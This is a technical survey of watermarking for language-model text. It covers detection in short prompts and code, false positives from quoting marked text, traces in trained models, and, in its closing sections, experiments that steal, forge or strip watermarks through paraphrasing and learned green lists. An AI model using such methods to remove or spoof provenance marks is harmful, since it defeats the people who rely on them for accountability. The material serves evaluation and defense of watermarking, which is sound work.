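Editing the same percentage of tokens weakens watermark detection less in a long text than in a short one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* gives an example in which an attacker changes 200 of 1,000 green tokens, which spoils at most 400 scores. With half the vocabulary on the green list, the remaining 600 green tokens still give z = 6.3. In a 30-token prompt, changing six tokens could spoil 12 scores, and the remaining 18 green tokens would give z = 1.1, which is too low to indicate a watermark.

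Rewriting the whole text removes almost all of the mark. When a small Llama model paraphrased 200-token answers, the detectors found only 5% of those marked with textGrain and 6% of those marked with TextSeal2. A person who rewrites a suggestion in their own words would probably leave even less of the mark.

A better detector could recover part of the loss from partial edits. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee study texts in which a fixed share of positions keeps the watermark. They prove that as the text gets longer, the miss rate of textGrain's standard detector falls exponentially, but more slowly than the best possible test's. They also construct a test that reaches the best rate. These results are for long texts, so they don't establish how much the new test would help with a short prompt.

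Watermarks can also be used to estimate how much someone edited a text. Meta combined six keys that depend on two to ten preceding tokens. Edits break the longest contexts first, so comparing the scores under the different keys gives an estimate of the edit rate. When 12% of tokens were replaced, the estimate pooled over 1,000 answers was 11.7%. But for a single 200-token answer, the estimate was only informative up to an edit rate of about 5%. Using the longer contexts also made edited text harder to detect.

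### From test answers to real prompts

None of these tests covers texts under 100 tokens, though many suggested prompts are shorter than that. If every token adds the same average evidence, the signal shrinks with the square root of the length. Scaling down textGrain's 65% detection rate at 100 tokens on Qwen3.5-9B then gives a rough estimate of 12% at 30 tokens. This method is too pessimistic when scaling from 200 tokens to 100, where it predicts 52% and the measured rate is 65%.

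The editing test suggests a higher rate, since TextSeal2 detected 27% of answers whose remaining evidence was equivalent to about 34 tokens. That rate is probably too high for a text that is actually 34 tokens long, because extreme scores occur by chance relatively more often in short texts. A reasonable guess is therefore that TextSeal2 would detect between one in eight and one in four unedited 30-token prompts, assuming ordinary decoding, a 0.1% false-positive rate and wording as varied as an ELI5 answer.

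Many prompts will be less varied than that. A prompt about a billing module has to name the module and the problem, often in terms the user has already introduced. Some suggested prompts are open-ended and wordy, so they may resemble ELI5 answers, while others may be closer to mathematics. The AIME results suggest this difference could matter more than which watermark the provider uses.

The 100-token figures come from the first 100 tokens of answers that could run to 200. A complete 100-token prompt differs from these passages because it has its own opening, instructions and ending. If the user assembles the prompt from three excerpts, a detector with a three-token context also loses nine scores, three at the start of each excerpt.

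Mixing in human text weakens the signal further. If a user surrounds a 50-token suggestion with 50 tokens of their own, s is one half, and the combined prompt is about as detectable as 25 marked tokens alone. Searching for the marked stretch can help. Sander, Chang and colleagues report that TextSeal's search still worked when human text made a document ten times longer, but they tested long documents, where the marked passages can be long enough to detect by themselves. Merging two suggestions from the same watermarked model strengthens the signal, because the detector can combine their evidence.

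However, random replacement may exaggerate the damage from ordinary editing. People adapting a prompt often change only one file name or sentence. If someone replaces a single block of 20 tokens in a 200-token prompt, a detector with a three-token context loses about 23 scores, and the prompt remains as detectable as 157 unedited tokens. If the same 20 replacements are scattered at random, the detector loses about 69 scores, and the prompt is only as detectable as 86 unedited tokens. To learn which pattern is more typical, researchers would need to let people edit suggested prompts as they normally do and run the detector on the prompts they send.

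## Watermarks in code and shell commands

Code leaves less room for a watermark than prose does, because swapping one token for another often breaks the program. *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a line that opens many Python programs. After `import numpy as`, the next token is almost certain to be `np`, with an entropy of only 0.048. If `np` is on the red list, either the model writes it anyway, which lowers the score of marked code, or the watermark makes the model choose a name that no Python programmer would expect. If `np` is on the green list, it raises the score of human-written code just as much as that of marked code.

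*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a watermark breaking a program. The model's most likely word after `return` was `sum`, which also appears in the reference solution, but `sum` was on the red list and `mean` was on the green list. The model wrote `mean`, and the code didn't run.

### One install command

Suppose the assistant in the billing example ends a reply with `npm install --save-dev jest`, which adds a testing tool called Jest to the project. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each step has only one alternative.

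| Token | Probability | Alternative | Entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm` | 99% | another package manager | 0.08 |
| `install` | 90% | the short form `i` | 0.47 |
| `--save` | 85% | the short form `-D` | 0.61 |
| `-dev` | 99.9% | another ending | 0.01 |
| `jest` | 99% | another package | 0.08 |
| Whole command | 75% | | 1.25 |

A distortion-free watermark that used all of this entropy would supply less than 1.25 bits of evidence on average, but catching nearly every marked prompt at a 0.1% false-positive rate takes about ten bits. With 1.25 bits, the detection rate can't exceed about 20%.

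He and colleagues derived a much stricter limit for whole texts. The model writes this exact command 75% of the time, but at most one key in a thousand is allowed to flag it. Summing their limit over all the wordings in the table gives a maximum detection rate of about 1%.

Practical detectors would do even worse. Under Aaronson's rule at full strength, the numbers assigned to the five chosen tokens would provide about 0.13 bits of evidence in total, so a detector would need nearly 80 such commands to collect ten bits. With a three-token context, the detector can score only `-dev` and `jest`, where the model had almost no choice. With a green list that depends on one preceding token, it can score four tokens. If the list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, all four are green in one out of 256 unmarked commands, or about 0.4%, so even a perfect score can't meet a 0.1% false-positive rate.

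Some commands contain free text, which leaves more room for a watermark. In `git commit -m "Fix rounding in invoice totals"`, the model composes the message. If the message has eight tokens and each is a choice between two equally likely words, it adds 8 bits of entropy, of which Aaronson's detector could use about 2.2.

### A 40-line script

A longer script with comments and freely chosen names is very different. Suppose it has 400 tokens. In the comments, the model chooses between two equally likely words at each step, and it chooses each new variable or function name from four options. The rest of the code averages 0.1 bits of entropy per token. This includes later uses of the same names, since the first use largely determines them.

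| Part of the script | Tokens | Entropy, in bits | Evidence under Aaronson's rule, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 80 | 80 | 22 |
| New names | 15 | 30 | 14 |
| Everything else | 305 | 31 | 1 |

The total of 37 bits is well above ten. A detector that weights all 400 scores equally would recover less, because the 305 predictable tokens add noise and almost no evidence.

Nearly all the evidence is in text that the user can change without affecting what the program does. Deleting the comments leaves about 15 bits of evidence, and also renaming the variables and functions leaves about 1 bit.

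### What theory allows when most tokens are predictable

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that a robust watermark can exist even when most tokens carry very little entropy. The watermark is also undetectable, which means no efficient test can distinguish marked from ordinary output without the key, however many outputs it examines.

The scheme uses a pseudorandom code, which generates bit strings that look random but that a key holder can recognise even after many bits have changed. A secret hash assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. At each step, the software draws two tokens from the model's distribution. If their bits differ, it outputs the one whose bit matches the next bit of the code string. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random.

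The theorem requires a fixed share of the tokens in a long enough stretch of text to have at least one bit of "empirical entropy", meaning that the model gave each of them a probability of one half or less before writing it. For such a token, the two draws differ at least half the time, and the hash gives two different tokens different bits half the time. The code string therefore controls the output at least a quarter of the time, and the token matches its code bit with probability at least 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2, or 5/8. Earlier schemes with similar robustness needed an entropy per token that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ignoring constants.

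When the text meets this condition, the watermark survives random replacement of any fixed share of tokens below one half. The replacements may depend on the token being replaced but not on its context. The proof also assumes that it is very hard to solve learning parity with noise, a standard cryptographic problem that involves recovering a secret from equations, some of which are wrong.

Handling other kinds of edits requires stronger assumptions. For random deletions, Mazor and colleagues assume either that the errors from embedding the code are independent, which they consider unrealistic for natural language, or that someone will construct a stronger code than any now known. They rely on a less standard conjecture for edits that an adversary chooses, and the watermark tolerates only a tiny share of such edits, roughly proportional to the fourth power of the share of tokens that have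 enough entropy.

If a text has one bit of entropy per token, no watermarking scheme can withstand an adversary who changes half the tokens. Suppose every token is "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. By changing at most half of them, the adversary can reach half of all possible sequences. Either the detector misses some of those sequences, so the adversary can remove the watermark, or it flags them all, and therefore flags a random sequence at least half the time.

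The theorem gives no guarantee for the install command, because the model gave every token in it a probability well above one half. In the script, 95 of the 400 tokens qualify. At the minimum rate in the proof, about 47% of the script's bits would still be wrong. At that error rate, even a detector that already had the code string would need about 2,700 tokens to catch half of marked texts at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

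An older scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir may be better for text that users paste without changes. According to Mazor and colleagues, it works with even less entropy per token, but only if a large enough block of the output stays unchanged.

### Marking only the uncertain tokens

Lee and colleagues designed SWEET, the first well-known watermark for code, in 2023. It is a green-list scheme that watermarks a token only if the entropy of the model's choice is above a threshold. The detector estimates the same entropies and ignores every token below the threshold, which removes most of the random variation that predictable tokens would add.

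They tested it with StarCoder, an open model for programming, on three sets of Python problems whose human-written solutions average 57 tokens. The table gives the best detection rate they found when they accepted a drop of roughly 10% in the number of problems the model solved. The false-positive rate is just under 5%.

| Problem set | Solved without a watermark | Solved with green list | Detected with green list | Solved with SWEET | Detected with SWEET |
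|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40% | 32.6% | 84% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 18% | 33.8% | 59% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15% | 23.7% | 38% |

SWEET clearly improves on the plain green list, but these numbers make both methods look better than they are. Lee and colleagues selected them from many combinations of settings, and a 5% false-positive rate is too high for screening everyday prompts.

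In the same test, the detector for the distortion-free watermark caught only 4% to 9% of marked programs, hardly more than the false-positive rate. Making the model's choices more random raised the detection rate to between 33% and 43%, but the model then solved only about half as many problems, with or without a watermark.

Renaming variables lowered every watermark's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked program scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Renaming every variable lowered SWEET's AUROC to about 0.8, because names make up a large share of the high-entropy tokens in code.

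### Getting more from near-certain tokens

SWEET skips predictable tokens. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, instead try to get as much evidence as possible from these tokens without changing the model's average probabilities. They report that in routine tasks with Llama and Mistral models, the most likely token has a probability of at least one half at more than 90% of steps.

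If a detector gives each token a score of 0 or 1, a watermark can raise the average score by at most about (1 − λ)/2 in the worst case, where λ is the probability of the most likely token. SimplexWater reaches this limit, so no other watermark with 0-or-1 scores has a better worst case. It uses a design from error-correcting codes that gives any two tokens different scores under about half of the key's values.

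Because of this limit, detecting a watermark takes far more tokens when the text is predictable. If the most likely token has a probability of 50%, the average score can rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the average marked text reaches the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate after about 38 tokens. If that probability is 99%, the average score can rise only to 0.505, and the average marked text needs about 95,000 tokens to reach the same threshold.

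HeavyWater draws scores from a distribution that occasionally produces very large values, rather than restricting them to 0 and 1. One favourable token can therefore supply a lot of evidence. Tsur and colleagues show that Aaronson's rule is a special case of this approach, with a less extreme distribution.

On LCC, a collection of code-completion tasks, they measured detection strength as −log₁₀ p, where p is the probability that unmarked text would score as high. Replacing the green list with their schemes, while using the key in the same way, improved this measure by up to 250%. A 250% gain would turn a 1-in-100 result into a 1-in-10-million result. They also report no loss of quality on a set of writing and coding tasks. Their main results use outputs of about 300 tokens and give p-values instead of detection rates, so they can't be compared directly with SWEET's.

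*SSG* (Gu, Du and Grundy, 2026) fixes a different weakness of the green list. When only two tokens are plausible, a random split that makes half the vocabulary green puts both on the same list half the time, and the watermark then has almost no effect. SSG ranks the tokens by probability, pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and uses the key to choose which token in each pair goes on the green list.

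When a model gives `install` a 90% probability and `i` 10%, and δ is 2, a random split makes the chosen token green about 61% of the time. SSG raises this to 72%, but it also makes the model write `i` 23% of the time instead of 10%. When one token has a 99% probability, SSG makes the chosen token green only 53% of the time, barely above chance.

On HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, at a 1% false-positive rate, SSG raised the detection rate from 22% to 39% for the plain green list, from 29% to 50% for SWEET, and from 33% to 51% for EWD, a 2024 method that gives uncertain tokens more weight instead of using a cutoff. The model solved 31.8% of the problems without a watermark and 25.6% to 29.9% with one, and SSG did not consistently change this. On MBPP, EWD with SSG reached a detection rate of 74%. After GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the code, its detection rate was 7% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP.

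These tests raise doubts about relying on the detector's stated false-positive rate. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flagged 8.5% of LLaMA-3-8B's unmarked HumanEval answers and 13.6% of its unmarked MBPP answers, possibly because the researchers set the threshold on human-written solutions and unmarked code from a model scores differently.

Another approach is to choose among whole outputs instead of single tokens. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026), in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, argue that a model writing one token at a time settles on one wording and misses other acceptable ones. Their scheme, SeqMark, generates complete sentences until one falls in a region that the key accepts. When translating single sentences from German to English, its F1 score (which combines precision and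 recall) was 77%, compared with 46% for the green list. Le, Ritter and Goyal expect code to have fewer acceptable wordings than translation. For the install command, the gain would be small in any case, because all its possible wordings together have only 1.25 bits of entropy.

### Code without the surrounding text

A model's answer to a programming question often includes comments and a paragraph of explanation. In *CODE ACROSTIC*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that much of the watermark in such answers was in the natural language. SWEET's detector caught 87% of watermarked HumanEval answers from DeepSeek-Coder-1.3b on the full text, but 16% after they removed the natural language. EWD's detection rate fell from 87% to 21%.

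They describe this as an attack, but ordinary copying could have much the same effect. A programmer who copies only the code block leaves out the explanation, which carries the watermark best.

Lin and colleagues' own method, Code Acrostic, uses a "cue list" of tokens after which code tends to vary. They build the list by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in a separate collection of text. The software marks only the tokens that follow a cue, and the detector scores only those. The method detected 85% of answers with natural language included and 35% with code alone, about twice SWEET's rate. Lin and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate for these results, so the drops in detection when natural language is removed are more informative than the rates.

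With Code Acrostic, the model solved 51.2% of the problems, compared with 53.1% without a watermark and 54.9% with SWEET or EWD. The gain with SWEET or EWD is three problems out of 164, which could easily be chance. The AUROC was 0.77 for Code Acrostic, 0.75 for EWD and 0.69 for both SWEET and the plain green list.

### Detectors that need the original prompt

SWEET and EWD need a model to estimate how predictable each token was, which is hard without the original conversation. In the billing example, `jest` was almost certain because the programmer had asked for Jest. A model given only the pasted command might treat `jest` as one of thousands of possible packages and give it a lot of weight, although the watermark had almost no influence on it.

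SSG depends even more on the earlier conversation, because the model's ranking also determines which tokens are green. With the wrong context, the detector can reconstruct the wrong lists of green tokens.

Gu, Du and Grundy tested this by replacing the original prompt with a generic request for a Python function. They measured detection rates on HumanEval at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, original prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, generic prompt | LLaMA-3-8B, original prompt | LLaMA-3-8B, generic prompt |
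|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 22% | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| Green list with SSG | 39% | 23% | 14% | 7% |
| SWEET | 29% | 32% | 8% | 9% |
| SWEET with SSG | 50% | 31% | 24% | 10% |
| EWD | 33% | 43% | 27% | 19% |
| EWD with SSG | 51% | 28% | 59% | 20% |

Losing the prompt removed most or all of SSG's advantage. The plain green list was unaffected because its detector doesn't use a model. EWD without SSG did better with the generic prompt on Qwen and worse on LLaMA, and it isn't clear why.

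Even the generic prompt helped, because it correctly identified the text to the detector's model as a Python function. A service that receives a pasted line may be unable to determine whether the line is a command, a file name or part of a sentence.

Needing the original model is a smaller problem than needing the prompt. Gu, Wang and colleagues estimated entropy for EWD with the original 15.5-billion-parameter model and with smaller relatives. At a false-positive rate below 5%, switching from the original to a 1-billion-parameter model lowered detection from 78% to 75% on HumanEval and from 68% to 57% on MBPP. Their own method uses a small trained network that predicts only whether the next token's entropy is high or low. It has 130 million parameters in total and detected 79% on HumanEval and 53% on MBPP, about the same as SWEET with the full model.

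A provider that has stored the earlier conversation could recover the original prompt, but it could also search those records for the command itself. Without such records, it needs a scheme whose detector works without the prompt. The detectors for the plain green list, Aaronson's rule, HeavyWater and SimplexWater need only the text and the key, while Code Acrostic's also needs its cue list.

### One-line commands remain untested

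No published study appears to have tested watermark detection on one-line shell commands. The existing tests of code use much longer text. *Signature filtering* (2026), which compares four watermarks on six models, uses 200-token passages even for short programming problems. Gu, Du and Grundy, following earlier work, leave out any answer of 15 tokens or fewer, which would exclude the install command and most others like it.

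A useful test would need both commands that people wrote themselves and commands from a watermarked model. Many commands would appear in both groups, and no detector given only the text could tell which group those came from. The test could still measure how much evidence of a watermark there is in longer commands, such as those with several options, a search pattern or a message.

*Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), the closest work on agents, marks an agent's steps rather than its wording. A second model adds extra steps to the record of the agent's work, such as checking which version of a library is installed. These steps are the watermark, so a user who copies a single command from the session will usually leave it behind.

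## Watermarks that appear in text the marked model did not write

A detector can find a watermark in a message that a person wrote when the message repeats some of the model's words. This differs from the chance false alarms calculated earlier because the repeated words carry the mark. A person can reproduce the mark without meaning to, for example by quoting a phrase from an earlier reply.

### Quoting half a sentence

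Suppose the assistant in the billing example uses the green-list watermark and writes, "Before you change the code, it is worth checking whether the invoice totals drift when several discounts apply at once." The programmer doubts this and types, "Why would the invoice totals drift when several discounts apply at once? We only allow one discount per order."

If every word and punctuation mark is one token, her question has 21 tokens, and a detector with a one-token context can score 20 of them. Nine of these, from "invoice" to "once", follow the same token as in the assistant's reply, so they have the same colours as they did there. The other 11 scores come from her own wording.

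Suppose the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary and three of the 11 unquoted tokens are green, about what chance predicts. Those 11 tokens alone give a z of 0.2. If eight of the nine quoted tokens are also green, the total is 11 green tokens out of 20 and z rises to 3.1. Only 0.4% of unmarked texts of this length score that high, so a detector with a 1% false-positive limit would flag the question.

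Eight green tokens out of nine is an unusually high count. If marked tokens are green half the time, a question with a nine-token quotation has at least 11 green tokens about 6% of the time. That is still about 15 times the rate for a question entirely in her own words.

Anthropic describes its watermark as a way to determine the likelihood that Claude "was involved in writing the text". By that standard, flagging a question like this would be correct, because the model wrote half of it. But the programmer is disputing the suggestion, so the flag would be misleading evidence of a relayed instruction.

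### Two chatbots in conversation

Khachaturov and colleagues call this effect mimicry. To measure it, they had a watermarked model chat with an unmarked one about everyday topics such as the weather and hobbies, with instructions to write at least 50 words per message. They used Guanco-7B and Guanco-13B, two small open chatbots, and tested both the green list and Aaronson's rule. In most tests, the watermark used sequences of four tokens.

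The table shows how often the detector flagged the unmarked model's replies, scored one at a time or joined in groups of five, at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Marked model | Unmarked model | Aaronson's rule, one reply | Aaronson's rule, five replies | Green list, one reply | Green list, five replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanco-7B | Guanco-7B | 3.7% | 6.6% | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Guanco-7B | Guanco-13B | 3.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 18.2% |
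| Guanco-13B | Guanco-7B | 3.9% | 8.4% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| Guanco-13B | Guanco-13B | 3.2% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| Guanco-13B | GPT-4o | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

When neither model had a watermark, the detector flagged 0.4% to 1.7% of replies, so the small models were picking up the mark. Replies were also more likely to carry the mark when the signal in the original message was stronger. With two 13B models and Aaronson's rule, the detector flagged about 6.5% of single replies to messages it had flagged, and about 1.7% of single replies to messages it had not.

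The exact rates are less certain because they are averages over three keys, and the rates differ widely between keys. The paper's text and table also disagree. For an unmarked Guanaco-13B over five replies, the text gives 4% for Aaronson's rule and 12.9% for the green list, which matches neither of that model's rows in the table.

The small models also repeated themselves far more than most people would. In the published examples, they keep writing lines like "I'm so glad we're able to connect over our shared interest", sometimes with the placeholder "[topic]" left in.

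GPT-4o showed little or no mimicry. Even with two-token sequences, which are easier to repeat by accident, its rates over five replies were 2.5% and 2.4%, with uncertainties of about one percentage point. Khachaturov and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on shallow repetition, but they didn't test this. They also point out that any model that quotes marked text will reproduce the mark.

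### Do people pick up the mark?

The evidence about people is much weaker, because Khachaturov and colleagues didn't test human messages for a watermark. They used Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models to estimate whether a machine wrote a text. They ran it on two collections of chats, using 520 conversations of at least 100 turns from ShareGPT and 446 of at least 50 turns from WildChat. As the conversations went on, scores for the human turns became more spread out and more of these turns looked machine-written.

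This could mean that people adopt a model's style, as they do with human conversation partners, or that they paste more of its text back in. The test can't separate the two. Khachaturov and colleagues caution that the effect may not appear in short exchanges.

Adopting a model's style wouldn't be enough to carry over its watermark. Each token's score depends on the tokens before it, so a person has to repeat an exact sequence. Someone who uses words the model often uses, but in new sentences, might get a more machine-like score from Binoculars without raising the watermark score. Technical conversations probably involve more exact repetition, because people need to repeat error messages, function names and the wording they are asking about.

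### Traces in models trained on marked text

A prompt can also come from another company's model, which may have learned part of the watermark during training. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) by training Llama-1-7B on 100,000 questions and answers written by Llama-2, a varying share of which carried a green-list watermark. With full access to the trained model, they could detect the trace with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the training text was marked. When they could see only the model's output and didn't know its training data, at least 10% had to be marked.

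These tests pooled hundreds of thousands of tokens. The ordinary detector works poorly on a trained model's output because the model can only have learned the mark for sequences that appeared in its training text, and longer contexts make those sequences rarer. When the model was trained only on marked text and 30,000 tokens were scored, the green list gave an average p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a one-token context, but only about 0.04 with a four-token context. Scaled down to a 30-token prompt, these results correspond to z-scores of about 0.4 and 0.06, which are far too small to notice.

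Later work found the same kind of trace with newer watermarks. Sander, Chang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 to 2,400 watermarked solutions to mathematics problems. The mark carried over to the trained model whether the solutions were watermarked with Aaronson's rule, TextSeal or SynthID-Text. The researchers again pooled more than a million tokens to measure it.

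In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 models trained on watermarked mathematical reasoning. Using only the models' output, the 2024 method detected 29% of them with a one-token context and 1.3% with a three-token context, at a 0.1% false-positive rate. A new method detected 79% and 45%, respectively.

The new method runs a model's answers through a small reference model and calculates how the reference model's parameters would have to change to make those answers more likely. It removes the changes that answers from unmarked models also produce, then checks whether the remainder resembles text watermarked with the real key more closely than text watermarked with decoy keys the provider has never used. Reaching a 0.1% false-positive rate requires at least 999 decoys. The method combines answers to many prompts, so it can identify a trained model but wouldn't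 help with a single message.

A model can acquire a watermark without seeing any marked text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student model acquired one from the numerical scores another model gave the student's answers. The mark appears in the form of the answers and in how the student solves problems, so a detector that scores word choices wouldn't measure it.

For a service testing incoming prompts, quotation is therefore a much bigger concern than training.

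### Why the usual false-positive rate can fail

The false-positive rates in earlier sections assume that unmarked text is statistically independent of the key. That is reasonable for a Wikipedia article, but a reply to a watermarked model can depend on the key. Suppose a programmer quotes an assistant's advice in a reply. With a different key, the assistant would probably have phrased the advice differently, and the programmer would have quoted different words. The exact formulas don't cover replies like this.

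Suppose a service receives a million messages like the programmer's, all written by users, and one in ten contains a quotation like hers. If the detector requires 11 green tokens, it flags about 3,500 of the 900,000 messages without a quotation and about 6,100 of the 100,000 with one. The quotations more than double the number of flags.

Khachaturov and colleagues recommend lower false-positive rates, but a stricter threshold removes a smaller share of the flags on quotations than of those raised by chance. Requiring 12 green tokens reduces chance false alarms by more than three-quarters, to about 840, and flags on quotations by less than two-thirds, to about 2,200.

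A provider could measure the problem on its own traffic by scoring messages with its actual key and with decoy keys. The decoys would show how many flags to expect by chance, and any clear excess under the actual key would come from the model's words. The comparison wouldn't show whether users had quoted those words or pasted in whole prompts.

Longer contexts make short quotations less of a problem. In the example, a one-token context leaves nine quoted scores intact, a three-token context leaves seven, and an eight-token context leaves two. Khachaturov and colleagues also found less mimicry with longer sequences, but longer sequences make the watermark easier to destroy by editing.

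### What it costs to ignore repeated phrases

Khachaturov and colleagues also propose repetition masking, in which the detector ignores sequences that already appeared in the marked text. When they tried this on green-list conversations with Guanco-13B, the mimicry disappeared.

This goes further than the usual rule of counting each sequence once within a message. That rule prevents false positives like the one reported in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), where an unmarked 256-token text repeated itself so much that its p-value was 10⁻²¹. But under that rule, a phrase copied from an earlier message is still counted the first time it appears in the new one.

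In a 2024 study, Sander and colleagues gave marked questions to a model that had never trained on marked text, and its answers sometimes repeated parts of the questions. Even with each sequence counted once, the average p-value over a million tokens was below 10⁻³⁰. When they also ignored tokens whose preceding context had appeared in the question, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) also warns that a model may repeat a green sequence by copying it from its context.

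The correction works because the green lists for different contexts are unrelated. If a context didn't appear in the marked text, the next token has only the usual chance of being green. In the billing example, masking removes the nine quoted scores and leaves 11 from the programmer's own tokens. Three of those tokens are green, which is ordinary for unmarked text.

If a user pastes the assistant's suggested prompt into the same conversation unchanged, masking repeated text removes all the evidence that a model wrote it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* notes that skipping repeats within a text can make a detector more sensitive, because repeated phrases tend to be predictable. Here, though, the repeated phrases are the text that the service wants to recognise.

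Masking also makes the watermark harder to detect when it removes only part of a short prompt. The table below extends the earlier calculation for a 30-token marked prompt in which half the tokens are green. Its values apply if the detector adjusts its threshold to the number of tokens left.

| Tokens left after masking | Detection rate at a 1% false-positive limit | Detection rate at a 0.1% limit |
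|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71% | 43% |
| 20 | 41% | 25% |
| 15 | 30% | 15% |
| 10 | 17% | 5% |

Even a new suggestion can lose tokens this way, since it will often reuse phrases from earlier in the conversation, such as "the billing module". If the context is one token and the detector ignores every context that has already appeared, it will soon skip every word that follows "the". Fewer tokens are lost if the detector ignores only repeated pairs of context and token, or if it uses longer contexts, which match by accident less often.

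In a new chat, the assistant's earlier reply isn't part of the conversation, so masking leaves a pasted suggestion intact and the detector can still find the mark. But masking also leaves the programmer's quotation intact if she asks her question there. The provider would need to retrieve the old conversation to discount the quotation.

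## Experiments on stealing and forging watermarks

Forging a watermark, or spoofing, means producing text that the detector reports as watermarked although the watermarked model did not write it. Researchers mostly worry about forgeries that make harmful text appear to come from a particular provider. Someone might also forge a watermark to make their own prompt look model-written. For example, a programmer whose prompt led an agent to delete customer records could claim that the assistant had suggested the prompt, and offer the forged watermark as proof.

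Nobody needs to forge a watermark for an ordinary request. The programmer can ask the assistant to polish her wording, and the result carries a genuine watermark, as a translation does. Forgery is more useful when the model would refuse to write the text, or when the person doesn't want the provider to have a record of the exchange.

### Changing a few words of marked text

The simplest forgery changes a few words of genuine marked text, which takes no knowledge of the key. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, give the example of a marked passage praising an award winner as a problem-solver of outstanding character. The altered version calls her a troublemaker of questionable character, but the share of green words falls only from 95% to 85%.

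The same thing could happen to the suggested prompt in the billing example. Replacing "rewrite" with "delete" turns it into an instruction to delete any function that handles currency. If "rewrite" is a single token, the change affects two of about 18 scores when the detector uses one token of context, and four of about 16 when it uses three.

An attacker can change the meaning of watermarked text without removing the watermark because watermarks are designed to survive some editing. A detector's score doesn't depend on what the words mean, so replacing words with their opposites should have about the same effect as the synonyms in OpenAI's editing test. Liu and colleagues tested this on news articles that Llama-3.1-8B had paraphrased with a green-list watermark. Reversing the sentiment lowered the detector's AUROC only from 1.00 to 0.99, and inserting hate speech didn't lower it.

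This kind of change doesn't make the watermark easier to detect in a prompt that is too short for reliable detection. But if the detector finds the watermark in the original prompt, it will often find it in the altered one too. The watermark is then very poor evidence that a model wrote the instruction, even though it is good evidence that a model wrote most of the words.

### Stealing a green-list watermark

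To put a watermark on entirely new text, an attacker first has to steal it, which means learning part of its pattern. The best-known experiment is by Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. Without access to the detector, they collected 30,000 replies from a marked model and compared its word choices with those of an unmarked model. Words that were unusually common after a given context were probably green, and a second model could then favour them in new text.

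At ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, the replies would have cost $42. About 10,000 replies worked nearly as well.

Jovanović and colleagues counted a forgery as successful if a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate found the watermark in it and GPT-4 rated its quality at 6.5 or more out of 10. When Mistral-7B wrote the forgeries, 80% to 86% succeeded against the main target, a green-list scheme called SelfHash. The attack also worked for harmful requests, which one of the watermarked models always refused but Mistral-7B almost never refused. In the test closest to making a person's own request look model-written, they used a paraphrasing model to add the watermark to existing text, and at least 74% of attempts succeeded.

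SelfHash takes three preceding tokens into account, but its green list depends only on the candidate token and whichever token in the sequence has the lowest hash value. The attacker can therefore learn a lot from shorter patterns, which are more common than any particular sequence of three. A variant that combined all three preceding tokens was harder to forge, with success rates of 54% to 77%.

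The forgeries averaged about 450 tokens, and a prompt would be much shorter. In the SelfHash tests with Mistral-7B, the typical forgery had a z-score between 6 and 9. Scaled down to 30 tokens, those scores become 1.5 to 2.3, below the roughly 3.1 required for a 0.1% false-positive rate. Most forgeries of that length would therefore fail, although a forger could try several wordings in case one passes.

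Stolen patterns can also help remove a watermark. On long texts watermarked with SelfHash, one paraphraser almost never removed the mark by itself, but did so more than 80% of the time when it used the stolen pattern. This matters less for short prompts, where ordinary rewording usually removes the mark.

### Stealing from newer schemes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, improved on this attack with a method called Adaptive Stealing. Earlier attacks make one fixed guess about how the watermark uses the preceding words, while Adaptive Stealing keeps several and chooses among them at each step. They gave both methods 10,000 marked texts from OPT-2.7b or Llama3-8b, then measured how many 200-token forgeries passed at a 1% false-positive rate.

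| Watermark | Genuine marked text detected | Forgeries detected as marked, 2024 method | Forgeries detected as marked, Adaptive Stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 6–19% | 36–48% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 2–4% | 4–13% |
| Unbiased, a distortion-free scheme | 97–100% | 5–9% | 18–20% |

The 2024 method did far worse here than in its original tests, even though this detector allowed ten times as many false positives. The method had a third as many texts to learn from, and its forgeries were less than half as long. The models and the version of the green list were different too, so an 80% success rate in one experiment is weak evidence of how well the method would work on another watermark.

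Adaptive Stealing clearly works against the green list, but many of its SynthID-Text forgeries failed. In the worst case for the attacker, 4% passed, compared with the 1% expected by chance. These rates also include badly written forgeries, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack reduces text quality by a relatively large amount.

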